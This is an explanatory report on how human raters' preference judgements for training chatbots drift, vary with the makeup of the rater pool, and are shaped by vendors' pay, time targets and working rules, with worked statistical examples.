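Without repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping that person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as between themes, which the researchers took as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

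A rater who consistently judges each request by how dangerous it is can also get a high ratio. Such a rater might give 5 to a question about recognising the signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for encouragement to do it, so their scores would vary widely within one theme. The filter may therefore have removed some careful raters along with the erratic ones.

The flips came from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or about 18.7%, which appears to be the source of the published figure. If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped only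 17 verdicts, or about 11%. Li and colleagues had also chosen their prompts to include many borderline cases, whose verdicts flip easily.

Ghafouri and colleagues have more direct evidence, but less of it. They identified three pairs of prompts in the PluriHarms data that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 17% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen real differences between them.

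They also used PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot answers and sometimes saw the same answer again. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical prompt and answer differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how often such differences occur. For near-identical items, they estimated that scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in the main analysis and 55% in a check that used many more pairs.

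All of this shows that raters are inconsistent, but not that their standards moved in a particular direction between rounds. To detect such a shift, researchers have to show raters the same items again and record which way their ratings change.

### Detecting drift with anchor items

An anchor item is a fixed comparison that a laboratory shows again in later rounds so that it can check the new verdict against the earlier one. It doesn't need a right answer, unlike a gold item, which has an agreed answer and tests whether a rater is doing the job properly.

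For example, a laboratory might choose 400 pairs in which one answer is longer than the other. The same raters judge them in rounds 1 and 5, under the same instructions:

| | Chose longer in round 5 | Chose shorter in round 5 | Total in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose longer in round 1 | 168 | 72 | 240 |
| Chose shorter in round 1 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Total in round 5 | 208 | 192 | 400 |

Raters changed their verdict on 112 pairs, or 28%. They switched from the longer answer to the shorter one on 72 pairs and the other way on 40, so support for the longer answer fell from 60% to 52%. Ordinary inconsistency alone would produce about as many changes, but they should split roughly evenly between the two directions.

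The standard error of the net change is the square root of the number of changed verdicts:

√(72 + 40) ≈ 10.6

Chance alone would produce a net change as large as 32 roughly once in 400 tries, so the raters have probably come to favour shorter answers. Smaller shifts take more anchors to detect. If 28% of verdicts changed again, a laboratory would need about 880 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift.

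The calculation fails if the laboratory chooses anchors by their first verdict. If it had kept only pairs in which the longer answer won in round 1, every change would have gone towards the shorter one, and ordinary inconsistency would have looked like drift. The calculation also assumes that the changes are independent. If two raters account for most of the 72, the result is weak evidence about the others. Testing twenty features, such as tone, hedging and use of lists, will on average produce one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold.

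Raters can also recognise anchors, and may then judge them differently. Ziegler and colleagues note that Scale mixed test items from the starting policy into its work, and that these became distinguishable from the real items as the policy changed. Anchors from the first round have the same problem. Adding new anchors in every round helps, because the laboratory can then also track pairs that still resemble current work.

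Anchors also help separate the causes of a change in the data:

| Cause | Old pairs shown again | Newly collected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters expect more or value different things | Choices or strength labels shift | They shift in the same direction |
| Answers have become more alike | No shift beyond ordinary inconsistency | More near-ties |
| The laboratory rewrote the instructions | Choices shift from the date of the change | They shift from the same date |

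Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their first answer. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers almost at random but too few to detect drift in one person. With 20 repeats and a true consistency of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so laboratories would have to look for drift across the whole group.

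### Training on preferences that change

Developers can also build drift into the training method. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) starts from the observation that standard methods assume preferences never change, while preference data sets increasingly cover long periods. It replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with a dynamic version, in which an answer's score can depend on when the rater judged it:

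P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, t) − r(B, t))))

The accompanying training method, a variant of DPO called NS-DPO, reduces a comparison's weight by a constant factor as the comparison ages. If the factor is 0.5 per round, a comparison from the previous round counts half as much as a new one, and a comparison from five rounds ago counts about 3% as much.

In the anchor example, equal amounts of data from rounds 1 and 5 would teach the reward model that raters prefer the longer answer 56% of the time. Giving the round 1 data half weight lowers this to 54.7%, which is still 2.7 points above the current 52%. A heavier discount gets closer but wastes more data. With six equal rounds and a factor of 0.5 per round, the effective sample size is about 2.9 rounds, so the laboratory loses roughly half the statistical value of the comparisons it paid for.

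Discounting older comparisons also weakens what the reward model learns from early, weaker answers. These include mistakes that the current policy seldom makes but might return to if the reward model stopped penalising them. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, where the judge's standard never changed, pooling every round worked best. A laboratory that discounts old data without first checking whether its raters' standards have drifted may make its reward model worse.

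When anchors show drift, the newest standard isn't always the one the laboratory wants. If raters changed because clearer instructions corrected a misunderstanding, the laboratory can reasonably discount the old comparisons or pay for new judgements of the old pairs. If they changed because harmful answers became rare and milder ones began to look harmful, the same discount would train the policy to meet the stricter standard faster. The training method can't distinguish these cases, so laboratory staff have to read the anchors that changed and decide which verdicts to keep.

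## What happens when the pool of raters changes

Even if every rater judges as before, a reward model can learn different preferences in a later round when raters join or leave, or when some do more of the judging than before.

Suppose a laboratory's raters fall into two groups. When a concise answer competes with a more detailed one, the first group picks the concise answer 70% of the time and the second group picks it 40% of the time. At first, the first group supplies 80% of the comparisons, so the pooled preference for the concise answer is

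0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of about 0.58. The table shows what happens as the second group does more of the rating. The last column assumes that the policy starts equally likely to write either answer and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. Training the policy to its optimum then multiplies the odds of the concise answer by exp(gap / β).

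| Comparisons from first / second group | Pooled preference for concise | Score gap | Concise answers from the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 64% | 0.58 | over 99% |
| 40% / 60% | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 30% / 70% | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |

Once the first group supplies less than a third of the comparisons, the reward model scores the detailed answer higher. Policy training exaggerates the shift. With a 64% preference, the policy almost always produces the preferred kind of answer, while with a 52% preference both kinds remain common. The difference would be smaller if training stopped before the optimum, as it often does.

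Pooling comparisons from every round slows the change, since equal amounts of data from the first two rows give a gap of 0.32. The shift can also happen without hiring or firing, because a rater who doubles their hours doubles their influence.

### How few people can matter

Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 raters supplied about 80% of the data, according to Bai and colleagues. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 raters in Anthropic's published data. If 20 of the 115 shared 80% of the work equally, each supplied 4%, and the whole pool was equivalent to about 31 equally active raters. If those 20 raters' shares were unequal, the equivalent number was lower.

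Ouyang and colleagues kept the InstructGPT team to about 40 contractors so they could more easily stay in close contact with people doing the task full-time. The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that many preference judgements come from very small pools, which sometimes include the developer's own staff.

In a pool like this, replacing one rater can noticeably change the pooled preference. Suppose a rater who supplies 4% of the comparisons picks the concise answer 90% of the time, and the replacement picks it 30% of the time. The pooled preference for the concise answer falls by 2.4 points. Five such replacements would lower it from 64% to 52%, the same drop as between the first two rows of the table.

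Replacements won't usually all lean the same way, but small pools also differ by chance. If raters' individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two pools that are each equivalent to 31 equally contributing raters will typically differ by about 5 points, and two pools of 1,000 by about 1 point. Collecting more comparisons from the same people doesn't reduce this difference, because it only measures those people's tastes more precisely.

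When raters write the prompts, as they did for Anthropic, losing a rater also changes which topics come up. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to chatbots about subjects of their choice. Older people brought up elections and travel more often than younger people, and people in the United States asked about abortion more often than people anywhere else. These effects were modest, and people of many backgrounds raised each topic.

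*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports a related problem in data for testing language understanding. Researchers trained models on a data set without the examples written by one of its five most prolific contributors, then tested them on those examples. The models did not generalise to contributors absent from their training data. These contributors wrote examples instead of choosing between answers, so the result is better evidence about losing someone's prompts than about losing their choices.

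### Whether one pool can stand in for another

To test the effect of changing raters, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% among the training raters.

This is a weak test because the new raters came from the same vendors, so they probably resembled the training raters, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 training raters who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35.

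The new raters differed mainly in that they hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test, which selected people partly for agreeing with its researchers. The screened raters agreed with one another less than the new raters did, although screening might be expected to increase agreement. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible reason is that the new raters judged easier pairs.

Two groups can also have high agreement internally and still disagree sharply with each other. Suppose 87% of one group prefers answer A and 87% of the other prefers answer B. Two people from the same group agree 77% of the time, while two people from different groups agree only 23% of the time. The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 does test agreement across the two groups of raters, but the choice was easy, with raters preferring the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time in OpenAI's main results.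 People with quite different views on length or caution could easily have made the same choice.

For the second test, OpenAI divided its training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. The difference is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening, read the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in the same chat room. A laboratory can probably replace some of its raters with similar people without losing much accuracy. The tests give little reason to expect the same result if it switches to raters from a new vendor, country or profession.

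### Differences between countries and within them

PRISM's participants scored answers from 21 models, and the models' ranking depended on who did the scoring. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be noise, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

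Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. They drew between 10 and 100 people at random, found the model each group rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for non-white participants. No model was the first choice more than 45% of the time when shown alongside three others.

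These groups chose among finished models, whereas a reward model learns from many separate choices. But the example shows that a pool's choices can suit people well on average and still serve some of them badly, which a laboratory would miss if it checked only the average.

Country is also a poor guide to what an individual wants. Zhang and colleagues at Meta surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the answers were written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. All five countries contained large groups with opposing preferences, so replacing American raters with other Americans can still change the average.

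A difference between rater pools can affect the reward model only if the answers let raters express it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the policy writes only secular answers, both groups have to choose between two secular answers. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four answers generated by the models that Zhang and colleagues tested expressed traditional values or stressed economic and physical security.

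Researchers trained models on the choices of an AI judge that always favoured a given set of values. When the judge chose among ordinary answers, the trained models expressed those values better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. The figure rose to between 70% and 90% when one model had written all four answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. If the policy's answers are much alike, a new pool of raters may therefore seem to change nothing until the laboratory starts to vary the answers.

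Some tastes are also widely shared. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years to compare new models. The participants, who came from 52 countries, preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences to the untrained version. They also preferred longer answers, with each extra 100 characters raising the odds of being chosen by 57%. A change of pool might leave preferences like this largely intact.

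The returning participants' stated preferences had also changed little, although the share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When they reread their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% said these still reflected their preferences. People may endorse their own words too readily, and agreeing with a general statement isn't the same as choosing between two answers. Still, the result fits the idea that a pool's preferences can change mainly because its membership changes.

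Researchers have started to train separate models for different countries, but they have little data to train them on. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models for seven countries, trained on PRISM. *PLURAL* (2026) argues that PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries and is too small for country-specific training. *PLURAL* introduces a newer multi-country data set, with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

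### Specialists, layoffs and vendor switches

Laboratories increasingly look for raters with professional knowledge, which can change the pool in other ways. In NVIDIA's data set *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), India accounts for 2.8% of the raters for general tasks and 19.9% of those for coding. A laboratory that moves its budget from general chat to code may therefore change which countries its raters come from. Programmers may also care more about whether code runs than about how well the answer explains it, and might carry that habit over to ordinary questions.

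In September 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 of the people who label data for its models, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cites Business Insider. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that the team shrank from 1,500 people to about 1,000. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) quotes a company email telling staff that xAI was expanding its specialist roles and scaling back general ones. Reuters adds that xAI planned a tenfold increase in specialists.

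xAI hasn't published the split between the two groups, but an invented one shows how much such a plan could matter. Suppose the team had 1,200 generalists and 300 specialists, all equally active, with the same preferences as the two groups in the opening example. The layoffs alone would lower the pooled preference for the concise answer from 64% to 61%. Increasing the specialists to 3,000 would then lower it to 46%, so the hiring would have a much larger effect than the layoffs.

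In March 2026, xAI was recruiting bankers and credit analysts to train Grok, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reports. By early June, it had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

A lab that relies on a vendor can lose most of its raters at once. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. Scale also worked for Meta's competitors, who had reason to worry about what Meta might learn. According to Fortune (2025), Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave and had talked to rival vendors, and Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. Google had planned to pay Scale $200 million that year, according to a Reuters figure cited by Çelebi (2025) in *Google may cut ties with Scale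 AI after Meta’s $14.3B stake*.

OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). A spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI began winding down the relationship before Scale's deal with Meta because it needed more specialised data. OpenAI had come to rely more on newer vendors such as Mercor, which recruits experts.

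None of these reports measures the effect on a model. OpenAI's account suggests that the effect on its models was probably small, while Google may have had more to replace. Outsiders would struggle to detect a change because the companies were also changing their models and training methods. Even Anthropic's equal-data experiment couldn't separate the effect of changing raters from the effect of changing the policy.

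### Disagreement as error and as difference

How much a new pool matters depends on why raters disagree. Many developers treat disagreement as error, assuming that raters share one underlying preference but sometimes misjudge it through haste or inattention. If they are right, the remedy is to train raters better, remove the careless ones and average the remaining ratings.

Others hold that raters often disagree because they want different things. If so, averaging their ratings can produce a preference that nobody holds, and discarding contested items removes the cases in which values differ. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that training towards the average rater may be undesirable and that satisfying everyone at once is impossible.

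These views lead to different predictions about changing the pool. If raters share a preference and make only random errors, careless newcomers will move the pooled preference towards 50% but can't reverse it. A reversal like the one in the opening example requires either a real difference between the groups or an error that many raters make in the same direction, such as skipping the end of long answers.

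There is evidence for both views. In PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked a chatbot roughly the same question, whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was fixed in this way. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that a model could learn the habits of individual raters in two sentence-comparison tasks, though each task had only four regular raters. On the other side, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people contradicted themselves in their scores. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of this inconsistency, so a laboratory couldn't remove it by avoiding one kind of person.

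Neither view fits raters who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each rater may apply their own interpretation consistently, so showing them the same pair twice won't reveal the problem. The laboratory needs to ask raters what they mean by "helpful" and clarify its instructions before it concludes that their values differ.

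Some researchers object that statistical models with separate settings for each rater can already handle disagreement between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that disagreements with different causes need different treatment. A choice that reflects no preference should be dropped or given less weight, while a real minority preference should stay in the data.

### Overlap, weights and models of individual raters

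The most direct safeguard is to have outgoing and incoming raters judge the same pairs, in the same weeks and under the same instructions. A laboratory needs about 260 judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 64% to 52%, and about 4,100 from each to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 64% to 61%. All the new raters should take part, in proportion to the work they will do, or the test may miss the few people who end up supplying most of the data.

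Zhang and colleagues paid the raters for their own preference data set $28 to $90 an hour. At those rates and a minute per judgement, the smaller test would cost roughly $240 to $780 and the larger one $3,800 to $12,300. Permanent overlap in the data costs more. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Zhang and colleagues' data set, which took at least 25,820 of its 233,319 comparisons. With one rater per prompt, those comparisons could have covered ten times as many prompts. OpenAI mostly had one person judge each InstructGPT comparison, to save money.

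When a laboratory leaves a vendor or lays people off, time may be a bigger obstacle than money, because the old raters may be gone before anyone plans a test. The laboratory can still ask the new raters to judge a random sample of old pairs and compare their choices with the recorded ones. This is less reliable, because the instructions may have changed since the old choices were recorded, and the old raters' standards may have shifted before they left.

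If the groups differ, the laboratory can reweight the comparisons. Suppose the original mix was 80/20 and the first group now supplies only 40%. Restoring that mix means counting each of the first group's comparisons double and each of the second group's as a third, which reduces the effective size of a 10,000-comparison data set to 6,000. Reweighting can't restore the mix if one group has left entirely.

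The laboratory also has to decide which mix of raters it wants, and the original mix is not necessarily the right one. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight.

Weighting raters by age or country may not correct much for a change in the pool. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), models predicted how individuals would rate texts, and adding personal characteristics barely improved the predictions for people whose earlier ratings the models hadn't been given. Grouping raters by their choices on shared pairs would probably work better, since those choices measure preferences directly.

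These adjustments all require a record of who made each choice, which Anthropic's published data lack. PRISM links every rating to a coded identity and a detailed profile, but Kirk and colleagues warn that privacy risks remain because the conversations can be sensitive. OpenAI surveyed its raters anonymously, so it couldn't connect their answers to their comparisons. For legal reasons, it also couldn't choose contractors by demographic group, so a laboratory that finds a gap in its pool may not be free to recruit directly to fill it.

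A more ambitious approach gives each rater a separate reward model, or uses one shared model with settings for each person. The laboratory could then average the predicted scores with any weights it chose, even after some raters had left. *PRISM-X* tested a related method, a version of DPO that learned a short code for each participant. On a 100-point scale, people rated its answers only 1.5 points higher than those from a model trained on pooled preferences. The pooled model's answers scored 4.3 points higher than the untrained model's.

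Such methods also need a lot of data from each person. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024), which covers other labelling tasks, reports that models of individual raters did worst on the data set with the most raters. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* adds that a new rater with only a few recorded choices is hard to model. Half of PRISM's participants made 19 comparisons or fewer, but a rater who supplied 4% of Anthropic's data would have made more than 6,000, so these methods may suit the prolific raters whose departure matters most. However, a model of someone who has left will become outdated as the policy changes.

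## Vendors, pay and working rules

Most laboratories buy comparisons from vendors instead of hiring raters themselves. The vendors decide what raters earn, how long they may take and when they lose access to the work. There is a fair amount of evidence that these rules leave many raters hurried and insecure, but much less about how they affect the comparisons.

### From the contract to the comparison and back

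A laboratory first has to find a vendor that will accept it as a customer. According to Lambert, vendors can organise only so many people, so they prioritise customers that are well known or have large budgets. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. For mathematics and coding, the laboratory has to book raters weeks ahead, and it can't always postpone if its policy model isn't ready in time.

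The first weeks of a contract go mostly to calibration. For a small contract, worth about $500,000, Lambert expects the laboratory to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. He says teams hope to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. The vendor needs the laboratory's feedback on the early batches to correct its raters, so if the laboratory is slow to test them, the raters will probably repeat their mistakes. A team new to the process may see no improvement by the last weeks and still have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

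For raters, this cycle means work that starts and stops. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine that Almost Social (2026) excerpted in March. People across the industry described the same pattern. A laboratory finds, for example, that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, and then the job pauses while the laboratory tests how the batch affects the model. If the laboratory wants more data, it often wants a slightly different kind.

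New instructions can also cut into the vendor's margin. Suppose the vendor charges $15 per task, expecting each to take a rater 20 minutes at $30 an hour. The rater gets $10 and the vendor keeps $5. If the new instructions stretch the task to 30 minutes, the rater's pay rises to $15 and the vendor keeps nothing. To get its $5 back without renegotiating, the vendor has to cut pay to $20 an hour or get raters to do the longer task in the old time, and Dzieza reports that vendors do both.

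There may be further companies in between. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, supplies raters for Google. It employs some of them directly, while at least seven staffing firms employ others, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group. Each extra company makes it harder for information to travel in either direction:

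| Party | What it can see | What it often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The instructions and the delivered comparisons | Raters' time targets, unpaid hours and reasons for leaving, unless the vendor reports them |
| Vendor | Who the raters are, how fast they work and how they score on tests | What the laboratory will want next, and whether the last batch helped |
| Rater | The prompt, the answers, the instructions and the timer | Whose model it is, what the comparisons are for, and why the vendor rejected some of them |

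In Anthropic's early project, selected raters could contact the researchers directly, unlike raters who work for a staffing firm and don't know the client's name. Bai and colleagues invited these raters to a shared Slack channel and also emailed them, which is how the researchers learned that slow replies from some models were costing raters money.

### Who has described the working conditions

The union study is the most detailed source on raters in the United States. Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. The respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

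People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey, so its percentages may not hold for raters in general. Some respondents wrote content or screened videos instead of comparing answers. Some figures also contain errors. The summary puts the share who worry about paying their bills at 86%, but the two groups that make up this figure, 63% and 26%, add up to 89%. The study is better evidence of which rules exist and how they work than of how common they are.

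Survey respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Someone with the median wage and paid hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

Specialists can earn far more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. Rates for similar work differ widely. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily tally by the job board AITraining.jobs.

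But advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn. Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. That is about $133 each a day, so most must either work short days or earn much less than the top rates. Still, some Mercor contractors described their pay as excellent in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and many respondents to the union survey valued being able to work from home and choose their hours.

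### Pay by the task or by the hour

Paying raters by the task rewards speed. If a vendor pays $0.50 per comparison, a careful rater who takes two minutes on each earns $15 an hour, while someone who skims each in one minute earns $30.

Refusing to pay for bad work doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the vendor pays only when a trusted checker makes the same choice. If careful raters match the checker 73% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters matched one another, their pay falls to $10.95 an hour. Someone who picks at random and spends a minute on each comparison matches half the time and still earns $15 an hour. Raters disagree so often on close pairs that a vendor has to judge each person over many comparisons and remove those with poor records.

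Anthropic used both kinds of pay. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, a freelance marketplace where they could easily pay by the hour. People on Mechanical Turk, which generally pays by the task, produced data much faster. These are practitioners' observations, not experimental results, and they are weak evidence about whether hourly pay produced better comparisons. Different people use the two sites, and Anthropic assessed raters by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by which responses they chose.

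Hourly pay has the opposite weakness, since it rewards working slowly, so vendors monitor how workers use their time. Mercor's contractors install a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers. Dzieza reports that Mercor could deduct time the program classed as unproductive, and that the program prompted people to say whether they were working if they stopped typing for a few minutes. These prompts could interrupt someone who was carefully reading a long answer, since that involves little typing.

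### Time targets

About 69% of respondents to the union survey had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check videos that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes got paid for five, which would cut the $14 hourly rate reported by two Telus workers to $7.

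Some projects have a hard time limit instead. A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that tasks on certain projects expired after an hour and then paid nothing. In one project, people had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. This rewards attacks that are quick to find, so the data may include too few subtle failures that take longer to uncover.

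Raters can also skip tasks. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on to someone else because they had too little time, and a third did so frequently every week. If raters mostly skip long answers, the comparisons of long answers will come from the people most willing to rush them. The laboratory would notice only that these comparisons took slightly longer to come back.

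Raters may also underreport the time they spend working. A television producer told Dzieza that he switched off the tracking program while reading instructions and kept working unpaid after he passed the target, because colleagues who admitted going over had disappeared from the project. If enough people do this, the vendor will think an impossible target is reasonable, and a laboratory that uses response times to find careless raters will be relying on false data.

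### Tests, training and removal

Most vendors test raters and set a minimum score. A GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company expected 97% accuracy, although the written guidance didn't cover many of the answers that came up. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made its standards completely clear.

A 97% threshold makes sense when the test items have obvious answers. On close comparisons, where careful people often disagree, a rater can reach 97% only by learning to predict the reviewer. This raises agreement in the data but leaves less independent judgement in the comparisons. The former Outlier worker, a business specialist, described a reviewer with no business background marking down their answer. Managers advised against appealing and suggested submitting more good work to raise the average.

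Training workers costs vendors money, and many pass that cost on to the workers. About a quarter of respondents, including 56% of independent contractors, weren't paid for training time. 53% weren't paid for the tests they took to qualify for work. Unpaid reading time gives people a reason to skim the instructions. Forty-six percent said they were given tasks without proper training several times a week or more. An AI fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of unusable work. This is only one person's guess, but it fits Lambert's expectation that laboratories will discard much of the early data.

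Google's raters also had to work outside their expertise. Google had encouraged them to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024, according to the union study, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about drug doses is clear and well organised, but not whether the dose is right. If many ratings come from such raters, training on them rewards a model more for writing clearly than for getting the dose right.

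Vendors often remove people without saying why. About 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. The former Outlier worker lost access for three months over unspecified violations of the community guidelines, until a manager stepped in. The worker suspected an automated flag. Dzieza found that people on DataAnnotation, which Surge AI owns, learn they have been dismissed when they log in and find no tasks. Vendors have a reason to say little, because a fraudster who knows what gave them away can avoid it next time. But without an explanation, honest raters don't learn from their mistakes either, and raters who fear removal are less likely to report that an instruction makes no sense.

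### Secrecy and sudden starts

Mercor's contractors knew the laboratory only as "the client", and their contracts barred them from naming it even to colleagues. It makes sense to hide which model wrote which answer, since raters might favour a model they like, but raters can still know what the comparisons are for. A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is meant for children or for accountants has to guess what "helpful" means.

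The agreements also weaken raters' bargaining position. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has long worked in the industry, told Dzieza that raters can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done. One respondent to the union survey similarly complained of being unable to describe the work on a résumé.

Releasing tasks at short notice affects who does the judging. On one Mercor project, a manager would give half an hour's notice of new tasks, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out. Most of the data then comes from whoever is awake, quick and short of money, so the pool of raters can change from one batch to the next even when the vendor's approved list stays the same. Short notice also encourages long shifts. In the passage that Almost Social quotes, workers waiting to hear how long the tasks would last exchanged tips for staying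 awake.

Pay can also fall between projects. In November 2025, Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta on which about 5,000 people were earning $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same work for $16. One contractor saw this as a test of how little Mercor could pay without harming the data. Heidi Hagberg, a Mercor spokesperson, told Dzieza that the work is contracted by project, and that projects can grow, pause or end as clients' needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Contractors have filed three class actions arguing that Mercor controls them closely enough to make them employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale is settling.

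### What is known about the labels

Almost everything above describes how raters work. To show that a rule harms the data, researchers would have to assign it to raters at random and compare the labels. No published trial appears to have done this with pay schemes or time limits for comparisons of chatbot answers. In the nearest experiment, which used image tasks, Hata and colleagues found that a stricter pass mark drove people away but barely changed the accuracy of the work. Without random assignment, it is hard to know whether better pay makes people more careful or attracts people who were already careful.

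Two studies of other labelling tasks show how much paid work can be unusable. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used Mechanical Turk workers to label short texts and explain each label. It accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97% on earlier jobs, and still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49.2%). Workers had six minutes per submission but took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average. Approved submissions averaged 3 minutes, so rejected ones must have averaged about 1 minute 40 seconds. Most people finished long before the time limit, so it can't have caused much of this haste.

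The researchers had evidently learned little from the approval rates. Customers on such a site often have no practical way to check the work and approve nearly everything, so a high rate may mean only that earlier customers didn't check. The researchers also asked for written explanations, which made poor work easy to spot. In most preference work the rater just picks an answer, which doesn't show whether they chose carefully.

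Discarding bad work raises the cost of the work that remains. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people judge whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to disregard 23 of its 41 online workers. This raised the cost from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than the online workers who described themselves as experts in English. A vendor's price per comparison similarly understates the cost if the laboratory later discards half of what it bought.

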